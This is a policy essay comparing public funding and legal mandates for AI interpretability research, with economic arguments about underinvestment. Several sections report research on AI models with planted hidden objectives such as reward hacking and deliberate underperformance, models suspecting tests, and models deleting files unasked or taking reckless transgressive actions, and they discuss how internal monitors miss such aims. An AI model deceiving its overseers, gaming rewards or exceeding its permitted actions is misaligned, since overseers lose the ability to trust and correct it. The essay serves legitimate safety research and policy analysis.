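# Funding or Requiring AI Interpretability: Two Ways for Governments to Advance Understanding That Supports Safety

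## Interpretability, safety claims and the two policy levers

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside the model, in terms people can check. Most of it concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that make these programs know how they trained them but usually cannot explain why a program gives one answer rather than another. This matters to governments that want assurance that a powerful model will not do serious harm. A government that wants more interpretability research can fund it through grants, prizes, tax relief or purchasing, or require the companies that build the models to do it.

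### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network turns an input into numbers, uses simple arithmetic to combine them with other numbers called weights, and repeats this step through many layers until it produces an output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over a vast number of examples, until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design this training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Dario Amodei contrasts this with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, whereas no programmer wrote the steps by which Claude, the model that Amodei's company Anthropic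 sells, summarises a financial document.

Training can produce odd mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A test on ordinary holiday photographs would not expose this, since the fingers are nearly always there.

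A network also doesn't divide into natural pieces. Most neurons, its smallest computing units, respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Only a few stand for one thing, as early researchers hoped they all would. Amodei attributes this to what researchers call superposition, in which a network stores concepts on top of one another and so can express more concepts than it has neurons.

### How researchers look inside

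The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a statement is false. She gives the model a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, records one layer's activity for each, and trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier then sorts new statements correctly, that layer carries the information. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because probes detect correlations rather than causes, as Sharkey and colleagues caution.

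A probe finds only concepts the researcher thought to look for. To find others, researchers search for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, each corresponding to one concept. The usual method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Amodei gives the example of a feature for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

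Features connect to form circuits, which show the steps between question and answer. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can also steer a model by turning a feature up or down and watching what changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. As well as controlling behaviour, steering can help check whether a feature is labelled correctly, because turning the feature up should change behaviour in a way that matches its label.

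Interpretability research is still young. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticize the field for lacking an agreed standard of success, such as the benchmarks used in the rest of machine learning. They point to one comparison in which plain prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. They also note that most methods need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which the developers of many of the most powerful models keep private. A government can therefore fund years of excellent university research without giving the researchers access to the models that cause the most concern.

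### Safety claims, and what a loan applicant needs

Much existing law on explaining AI has a different purpose. A bank that refuses a mortgage may owe the applicant a reason, and Amodei observes that such legal duties keep opaque models out of mortgage assessment. The applicant receives a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the decision and may not reflect how the model reached it. Two common tools, SHAP and LIME, explain one decision at a time. SHAP divides the model's score among inputs such as income and existing debts. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on cases close to the applicant's.

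An explanation like this can help the applicant see whether the bank got her income wrong, or what she might change before she applies again. It gives almost no help to someone who must decide whether to release the model to millions of people, because it covers one input and the danger may lie in another. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research on why a model made a particular decision from research on how it solves a general class of problems. They consider a network understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

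A safety claim requires predicting how a model will behave on inputs that haven't been tested. It states that a given model, in a given use, has at most a stated probability of causing a specified serious harm. For instance, a developer might claim that its new model, offered to the public as a chat assistant, has less than a one in ten thousand chance per year of enabling an attack that kills a hundred people. A claim that leaves out the model, the use, the harm or the probability is too vague to check.

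A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim that a system is safe. The idea comes from older industries, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cite aviation, medical devices and defence software in their policy paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). They want AI developers to carry the same burden of identifying hazards, describing mitigations and showing that the system will not cross certain red lines. Governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts to assess the argument, and hold developers liable if their claims later prove false.

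The evidence in such an argument currently comes largely from behavioural tests, which examine only a model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues see two weaknesses in these tests. First, a test can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one. Second, an advanced model might behave differently under evaluation, in which case good behaviour in the test proves little. Evidence from inside the model could in principle help with both, and researchers have begun to check whether it does through blind audits, in which investigators look for a flaw that others planted in a model. Orgad and colleagues go further and argue that without interpretability, nobody can fully establish a model's alignment, meaning that its goals match human ones. They may be right about alignment, but it does not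 follow that every safety claim needs interpretability, because a developer can also argue from limits placed around the model, such as withholding the tools it would need to do damage.

### Mandates and subsidies

A mandate legally requires developers to do, show, disclose or permit something, and penalizes them if they don't. A subsidy is public money that lowers the cost of research or raises its reward. Each comes in several forms, which differ from one another about as much as mandates differ from subsidies.

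| Form | Who bears the cost | Who chooses the research | What triggers penalty or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate: prescribed method | Developer | Regulator | Skipping the required test |
| Mandate: performance standard | Developer | Developer | Failing to reach the required result |
| Mandate: disclosure | Developer | Developer | Failing to publish, or publishing falsehoods |
| Mandate: access for auditors | Developer, plus whoever pays the auditors | Auditors | Refusing access |
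| Subsidy: grant | Taxpayer | Funder sets the field, researchers propose projects | A successful proposal, before any results |
| Subsidy: tax credit | Taxpayer and firm together | Firm | Spending that qualifies |
| Subsidy: prize | Taxpayer pays winners, losers pay their own way | Entrants | Meeting the published goal |
| Subsidy: advance market commitment | Supplier first, taxpayer on delivery | Supplier, within the buyer's specification | Delivering a product that meets the specification |

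A performance standard leaves developers more freedom than any other mandate because it sets a required result but not the method. The most similar subsidy is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated specification. Both require the government to define success before anyone has achieved it. Grants do not, which makes them easier to start but harder to evaluate.

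American states have so far favoured disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. US Senate negotiators have discussed something closer to a performance standard. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not determine what would qualify as reasonable. Until that is defined, developers could choose their own methods but would not know what result they had to achieve.

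A legislature can use both levers. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, combined rules for the developers of the most capable models with a section on federal grand challenges in AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the two sponsors have since split the package along committee lines for procedural reasons. The duties on developers are now in the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to publish information about their models, write risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. By mid-September no part of the package had reached the House floor. Bengio and colleagues also ask for both levers. They propose funding through grants, prizes and advance market commitments, and a duty to give external auditors access to a model's internals from the start of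 development.

### A law that fixes a spending share

One proposal does not fit neatly into either funding or requiring. Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This is an appeal with no penalty attached. California state senator Josh Becker has since taken up a similar idea as legislation. His Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), which does not give the percentage.

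A law requiring the one-third share would compel developers, as a mandate does, and steer money toward research, as a subsidy does. The table's three questions are a fairly good way to classify it. The developer bears the cost, chooses the research within whatever the law counts as safety, and faces a penalty for spending too little. No public money changes hands, so the law is a mandate under the definitions above. Like a grant, though, it rewards effort, and a company that spent its third on fruitless projects would still comply in full. With a small change in drafting, the law could instead require companies to pay the money into a public fund that awards grants to outside researchers. The payment would then be a mandate and the grants a subsidy, and someone other than the developer would choose the work.

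A third would be a large increase over current practice, as far as outsiders can tell. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a rare account of how one developer divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of research computing during one week. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article on the same disclosure, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, instead puts safety monitoring at 6 to 12 percent of computing resources, depending on the type of research. Both figures measure computing, not money, and rest on the company's own estimate.

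Even so, 6 percent can serve as a rough guide. Out of every 100 units of research, 6 go to safety and 94 to everything else. The developer could raise safety's share to one-third by moving about 27 units from other research, or by leaving the 94 alone and adding 41 new units of safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. In the model, taking computing power from capabilities research delays more powerful models. If the computing power comes from the share that serves customers, those models arrive on schedule and customers get less service. A law that sets only a spending share lets the developer choose the source, so it might slow AI development at one company but not at another.

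In Gan's main scenario, safety work paid for by customers and concentrated early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. He presents these numbers as conditional and based on risk judgments. They also depend on the assumption that safety computing builds knowledge that reduces the danger. A legislature can require the spending, but it can't require that the spending produce this knowledge.

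Enforcement is harder still. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is more difficult, partly because genuine safety research can advance capabilities. For example, Orgad and colleagues credit interpretability findings with inspiring a new method of adapting models to particular tasks, and Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage. An auditor could reasonably classify either project as safety or as product development. A developer under pressure to reach one-third would therefore have an incentive to relabel existing work, which is one form of token compliance, meeting the letter of a requirement without producing the intended understanding. A developer could also spend the whole third on the eight other research areas that Bengio and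 colleagues list, and none of it on interpretability.

A spending share, like a grant, pays for research without specifying what it must achieve. A performance standard does specify the result, but it may require something that nobody yet knows how to do. Which lever is more likely to produce understanding that can support a safety claim?

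## What understanding must do to support a safety claim

A finding about a model's internals supports a safety claim to the extent that it meets four conditions: it is causal, its error rate is known, it holds for the model that people actually use, and outsiders can reproduce it. Without such findings, a government could fund hundreds of interpretability papers, or require every developer to report on its models' internals, and still not know whether a model is safe to release.

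### The four conditions

A causal finding shows that something inside a model affects what the model does. Researchers usually establish this by altering that part and checking whether the behaviour changes. Without this test, a convincing picture can mislead. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a 2020 paper in which researchers set whole layers of a network to random values and found that the maps barely changed. The maps therefore can't have been explaining what the network had learned in training.

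The error rate has two parts: how often a method misses a real problem, and how often it raises a false alarm. Some probes have good figures for both. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Other methods have no such figures. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a version of the model to turn internal activity into plain English. The company warns that these descriptions can include invented details, but treats a concept that keeps recurring in them as solid evidence. That may be reasonable, but nobody can quantify how often such evidence would be wrong.

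Findings also go out of date, because developers keep training a model until shortly before release. Anthropic ran its internal analyses of Mythos Preview on several early versions and cautions that the behaviours it found may not represent the final version. Findings can also stop holding when the input changes. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a DeepMind team that spent months identifying the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those components explained less of the model's performance.

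Reproducibility matters because the developer has an interest in the answer. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it, though the claim may still be true. They point out that the probe results above required the model's weights, its internal activity and held-out test data, which independent evaluators don't get under current rules. They therefore want pre-release testing to recognise internal evidence as a separate category.

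### Why absence is harder to show than effect

The claim that a particular feature affects a particular output concerns one part of a model, and a single good experiment can settle it. Anthropic could establish this for the Golden Gate Bridge feature by turning the feature up and reading the replies. The claim that a model has no hidden dangerous aim concerns every part of the model and every input it might receive, and it covers aims that nobody has thought to describe. Many failed searches for such an aim only make that claim more likely to be true.

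Behavioural tests have this problem because a model that conceals an aim throughout testing produces the same results as a model without that aim. Seth and Sankarapu therefore consider behavioural evidence sufficient to put bounds on bias, but not to show that a model has no hidden objective.

A model might also misbehave so rarely that no test of practical size would catch it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could do this by asking it 4,000 times to take a specified harmless action 1 percent of the time. Without help, the model never took the action. When Anthropic suggested a way to generate random choices, the model took it 18 times, or 0.45 percent. Results like these support a different argument, that the model lacks a skill it would need to hide an aim. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model lists secret keeping and opaque reasoning among the capabilities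 examined. This argument doesn't require interpretability, but it gets weaker as models improve, and it assumes that the model was trying when it failed.

Interpretability appeals to people because it might avoid these problems. Amodei hopes that looking inside models could let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks users rely on to get past a model's restrictions. Today developers can only discover each one by trial. But searching inside a model can also miss things. Researchers can't use probes to find an aim they haven't imagined, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may leave out the concept that matters.

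### Blind audits

Nobody has a collection of models with naturally arising hidden aims on which to test these methods, so researchers plant aims in models and ask other people to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model blind found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the data.

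This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of searching the data from the benefit of examining the model's internals. A team with both kinds of access might find the aim in the data alone. A second exercise from the same year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, is more directly relevant. Its auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough.

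Human audits are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the same audit. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator, which let them run the exercise thousands of times. They gave each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticizing AI regulation when particular laws came up. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

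In each run, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use at most one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which was behavioural, raised this to 58 percent. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as raw text, outside the usual chat format.

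Tools that used the model's internals did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool that steered the model toward honesty made results worse in almost every case, because the steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the investigator pursued them.

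Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. On an easy model, the investigator found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder added. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. Two behavioural tools, however, exposed the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the planted behaviour was faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The features were clearly related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Part of the shortfall is therefore due to the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable.

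AuditBench is reproducible, since anyone can download the models and rerun the audits. It also reports detection rates, which few earlier studies did. It gives no false alarm rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the scoring did not penalise nine wrong guesses out of ten. It is also uncertain how well the detection rates would carry over to a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant these behaviours changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so an aim that emerged gradually over a full training run could be harder to find.

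### A simple probe against a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders, which performed poorly in AuditBench, had also done so in an earlier test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in the method, and in 2025 they published a test of whether it was useful. They chose a task with a clear right answer, detecting when a user's request has harmful intent. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2, a small open model, and tested them on 3,850 requests from different sources, some disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

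Detectors built from sparse autoencoders did worse than an ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. The researchers had expected them to do well, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should ignore accidental patterns in the training data. The probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the detector fitted the training data well but still did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap for single features.

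The team decided to give fundamental work on sparse autoencoders lower priority but keep them as a tool. The autoencoders had helped the team spot flawed data. An early version of the experiment relied on a feature for question marks, which showed that only the harmless examples contained questions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that sparse autoencoders didn't consistently improve on simpler methods, which could spot flawed data about as well.

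The winning probe also reads the model's internal activity, so these results are not evidence against looking inside models. They show that a method can produce millions of plausible features and still lose to one that needs much less compute. They also favour safety claims about known hazards. Harmful intent is a known hazard with thousands of labelled examples, so researchers can train a probe for it and measure the errors. They can't do this for a hidden aim that nobody has described, because there are no examples to train on.

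### How developers have used interpretability in release decisions

Anthropic has published the fullest account of interpretability's role in a release decision, but interpretability did not decide the outcome. The company withheld Mythos Preview from general release because tests of the model's capabilities showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

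Interpretability had more influence earlier on. Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time. According to third-party notes on the card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, a team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about twelve quick assessments in parallel. During training, Anthropic also monitored features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity fell in the top 1 percent of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

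In one flagged episode, the model was supposed to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, a valid solution, and a feature Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. A test of the output would have passed this episode, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. The company says it fixed some of the training problems this monitoring exposed. This is a practical use of interpretability, although a top-1-percent threshold shows only that the activity was unusual, not how often such a flag is right.

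Anthropic also tested whether internal patterns in the model help cause destructive behaviour. It took records of sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, and cut each one off just before the act. It then had an earlier version of the model continue from that point with selected patterns strengthened. Patterns for positive emotions made destructive acts more likely, and patterns for rigour made them less likely. Features for wrongdoing made the act more likely in some contexts and led to caution or refusal in others. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a "wrongdoing" feature is active would therefore sometimes flag a model that is about to stop.

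Similar methods can help check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Researchers look for internal signs that the model suspects a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. According to the same third-party notes, Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so in about 29 percent of its main behavioural tests. If that is right, a developer that relied on outputs alone would have overestimated how natural its tests looked to the model.

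In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a later model, also sometimes takes reckless actions to finish a task, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the alignment risk from Fable 5, the closely related model offered for general use, as very low. The two statements are compatible, since the risk also depends on how often the model acts this way and how much damage it could do. But an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic relied on the interpretability evidence, or what finding would have stopped the release. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside review of another model's card, adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

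### Two arguments that interpretability will fall short

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and took part in the work on sparse autoencoders, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current line of research will provide highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. By highly reliable he means, roughly, a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to think interpretability could meet that standard, but he now sees many deep problems with it, such as superposition and the inherent error of even the best current tools. He also doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex system in unpredictable situations. He adds that researchers who find no circuit for deception can't be sure they didn't miss it, and that it's unclear whether they would need to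 understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent to rule it out.

Several readers answered him. One suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understand, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 percent of even the small parts of a model that researchers have tried to explain. So the suggestion would work in principle but is a long way off.

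A third reader argued that companies train their products hard to sound friendly, so a commercial model's internals may be more reliable evidence than its words. If so, experiments on lightly trained models overstate how well behavioural tests work. The results from AuditBench are some evidence against this, because stronger training against confession also made the internal tools less useful. But Sheshadri and colleagues applied that training through a small add-on to one open model, which is much less training than companies give their products, so the question remains open.

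Nanda still wants interpretability research to continue, as one safeguard among several. The value of an interpretability check then depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the other safeguards. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal scan each miss 14 of 100 flawed models. If their misses are unrelated, only about 2 of the 100 get past both, but if both miss the same models, all 14 do and the second check adds nothing. Governments therefore have a reason to fund or require internal checks even when a behavioural test scores higher, provided someone measures how often both miss the same models.

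Hendrycks and Hiscott object to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. A large model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, nobody would have needed so large a model. Any usable summary must therefore leave out unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. They describe the returns on a decade of this work as "roughly nonexistent" and would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracing every molecule. Hendrycks has worked on this alternative himself.

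Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument counts against trying to explain an entire model, but a safety claim about one specified harm needs only what bears on that harm. DeepMind's probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly without anyone explaining how Gemma works, and a probe is close to the kind of tool that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Their point about unusual cases still applies to the probe, because its score of 0.999 covers only the requests in the test, and an attacker will look for others. They also wrote in May 2025, before Anthropic reported using features to find problems in training.

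Orgad and colleagues blame the disappointing record partly on incentives. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without considering whether the methods are useful in practice, and reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, reviewers marked 21.8 percent of submissions as not practical enough. Orgad and colleagues would require a new method to beat prompting and further training, and to work in more than one setting. If they are right, awarding grants for academic novelty would reproduce the problem, and so would a mandate that any interpretability report could satisfy.

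### What a clean scan is worth

This invented example shows how much a safety claim depends on the detection rate. A company has a tool that scans a model's internals for a hidden dangerous aim. Outside researchers test it by planting such aims in 20 models, and the tool finds all 20.

A tool with a perfect score on this test may still miss some aims. If its true detection rate were 86 percent, it would still find 20 out of 20 about 5 percent of the time, because 0.86 to the 20th power is about 0.05. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the tool detects at least 86 percent of such aims. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 percent, the tool would have to find 299 planted aims without a miss.

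Suppose that, before any scan, experts put the chance that a new model has a dangerous aim at 5 percent, and that the tool raises a false alarm on 10 percent of models without one. Out of 10,000 models, 500 have the aim and 9,500 don't. The scan clears 8,550 of the 9,500. How much a clean result should change the experts' estimate depends on how many of the 500 the scan also clears.

| Detection rate | Flawed models cleared, out of 500 | Chance that a cleared model is flawed |
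|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 0.06% |
| 86% | 70 | 0.8% |
| 58% (the best tool in AuditBench) | 210 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 250 | 2.8% |
| 22% (the average in AuditBench on the hardest models) | 390 | 4.4% |

At 86 percent detection, a clean scan lowers the chance of a dangerous aim from 5 percent to 0.8 percent. But 86 percent is the rate for planted aims. If the tool finds only half of the aims that arise naturally in training, the chance falls only to 2.8 percent, and the test of 20 models would not reveal the difference. The AuditBench rows are rough because they combine that study's success rates with the invented false alarm rate, but they suggest that a clean result on a hard case would barely change the experts' minds.

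False alarms matter too. At 86 percent detection, the tool flags 430 flawed models and 950 sound ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are wrong. A company that had to delay a release after every alarm would be tempted to make the tool less sensitive, which would let more flawed models pass.

A stricter claim needs a much larger test. To bring the chance of a dangerous aim in a cleared model below 1 in 10,000, the miss rate would have to be under about 0.17 percent, and to show that, a tool would have to find about 1,750 planted aims without a miss. The aims would also have to differ from one another. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and a tool that finds four versions of the same behaviour has not passed four independent tests. Developers can tune their tools to any public collection, so someone would have to keep producing new flaws and keep them secret, as sealed-test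 competitions would require. Building such a collection would be expensive for the first developer to do it, and every other developer could then use it to check its own tools.

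## Why developers may do too little, and which lever answers which cause

Economists would expect a developer to build too small a collection of planted flaws, or none, because rivals can use what it discovers and much of the harm the work prevents would fall on people outside the company.

An invented example shows how the reasons combine. An interpretability project costs a developer 10 and returns 6 to the developer, 5 to its rivals and 4 to the public. The total return of 15 exceeds the cost, so the project is worth doing, but the developer would lose 4 and turns it down. Unless a law requires the project, the government has to offer a subsidy of more than 4 to change the developer's mind.

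### Findings that rivals can use

Arrow (1962) points out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that research produces information, which often costs very little to pass on but is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what a finding is worth until she has seen it, and by then she has it without paying. Using a finding in a product reveals part of it, and researchers who change employers take knowledge with them. Patents give only partial protection. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat. An inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using that discovery, but no workable patent system would make him pay for it.

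Arrow expects the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research. Much interpretability work fits this description. Sparse autoencoders came from signal processing, and Amodei writes that Anthropic and others found in parallel that these autoencoders could separate a network's concepts. Google DeepMind's published finding that a simple probe did better than sparse autoencoders could save other developers a costly mistake, but it is hard to see how Google could have charged them for it.

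Yet developers do fund and publish this research. Amodei says that several of the major AI companies have interpretability teams, that Anthropic invests in interpretability startups, and that it wants methods that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Spillovers can also encourage research, because a company needs its own researchers to use what others publish. A company may also do research to take profits from its rivals, which in theory could lead an industry to spend too much. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) acknowledges this effect but cites evidence that spillovers outweigh it, so research returns substantially more to society than to the firms that pay for it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) lists serious theoretical objections to public support but finds that the evidence favours a presumption of underinvestment. Both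 works concern research in general and predate today's AI companies, so they support a presumption that companies underinvest in interpretability but don't measure the shortfall.

The amount of work developers already do can't settle the question either. A developer might complete twenty projects that each cost 10 and return 12 to it, and still turn down the one in the example.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

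A factory has a reason to use labour and steel sparingly because it pays for them, but it doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does to the neighbours. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Similarly, an AI developer pays for its chips and staff, but may not pay for the damage when its model enables an attack on people who never used it. In the example, the 4 that goes to the public is harm of this kind that the project prevents.

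Developers bear some of the harm themselves. Customers leave after an accident, and victims may sue. Buyers also want models they can rely on. Amodei observes that companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. A developer that could set those limits would sell more, so the 6 already includes part of the safety benefit.

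This objection works well for frequent, visible faults, such as errors in a tax product, but it is weaker for the catastrophes that safety claims usually concern. A company can lose no more than it owns, and the damage could be much larger. A rare failure may also not happen within the period a company plans for.

### Interpretability that pays

Anthropic seeks a commercial advantage from interpretability, which Amodei expects to be greatest in industries that will pay extra for an explanation of a decision. He tells competitors who don't want Anthropic to gain this advantage to invest more in interpretability themselves. If he is right, competition will produce some of the research without government action.

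Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress think tank, gave the opposite diagnosis to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Watney (2023) argued in his testimony, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, that private companies naturally spend less time on a general understanding of how models make decisions than on finding commercial uses for them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, starts from a similar premise in *AI Forge* (2026), a programme for problems that it says lack immediate commercial applications. Neither source gives figures on what developers spend.

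Amodei and Watney can both be right, because profitable interpretability work may differ from the work that supports a safety claim. A bank will pay to know why a model refused a loan, but it has much less reason to pay for proof that a tool finds 99 percent of hidden aims. Suppose the developer in the example could also build a loan-explanation product, which also costs 10 but returns 11 to the developer, 1 to rivals and 1 to the public. If its team has time for only one project, it will choose this one, although society would gain more from the other. A tax credit for anything labelled interpretability would then pay the developer for work it would have done anyway. Jaffe and colleagues describe the same waste in tax credits for energy-saving equipment, which also go to people who would have bought the equipment without them.

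Secrecy makes this conflict worse. Arrow points out that a firm is likely to profit from basic research only if it can keep others from using that research. But a finding supports a safety claim only if outsiders can reproduce it, and rivals can usually copy a finding that outsiders can reproduce. A developer can keep rivals from copying a finding by hiding the details, but then the finding is nearly useless as public evidence.

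Stronger patents would have a similar drawback. The economist Richard Nelson published an early version of the spillover argument in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) admits he wrongly assumed that nobody could patent basic findings. Some patent holders have since used their rights to shut out competing researchers. Nelson still believes a field advances faster when many people with different ideas can build on its science.

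### Two failures call for two instruments

Environmental economists have studied the same pair of problems for decades. A company that invents a cleaner process loses part of the reward to imitators, and without pollution rules it has few customers. Jaffe and colleagues therefore call clean technology "doubly underprovided by markets". A pollution tax creates customers but doesn't stop imitators, so they also want research subsidies to compensate inventors. They regard a price or limit on emissions as the more important of the two policies, and warn that subsidies, which leave factories free to pollute, become expensive when governments use them as a substitute.

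*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) puts the argument into a mathematical model. In each period, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty machines. A successful scientist profits from her invention for one period, after which others build on it. Dirty technology starts out ahead and has the larger market, so without intervention scientists keep improving it until the environment collapses. The best policy includes a carbon tax to reduce pollution now and a subsidy to steer scientists toward clean research. A carbon tax alone could redirect the scientists, but it would typically have to be higher and would cut today's production by more than the pollution justifies.

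Suppose, in the example, that the public gets its 4 only if the developer delays a release to fix a flaw the project finds, and that the delay costs the developer 3. A subsidy of just over 4 would then pay for the research but give the developer no reason to delay.

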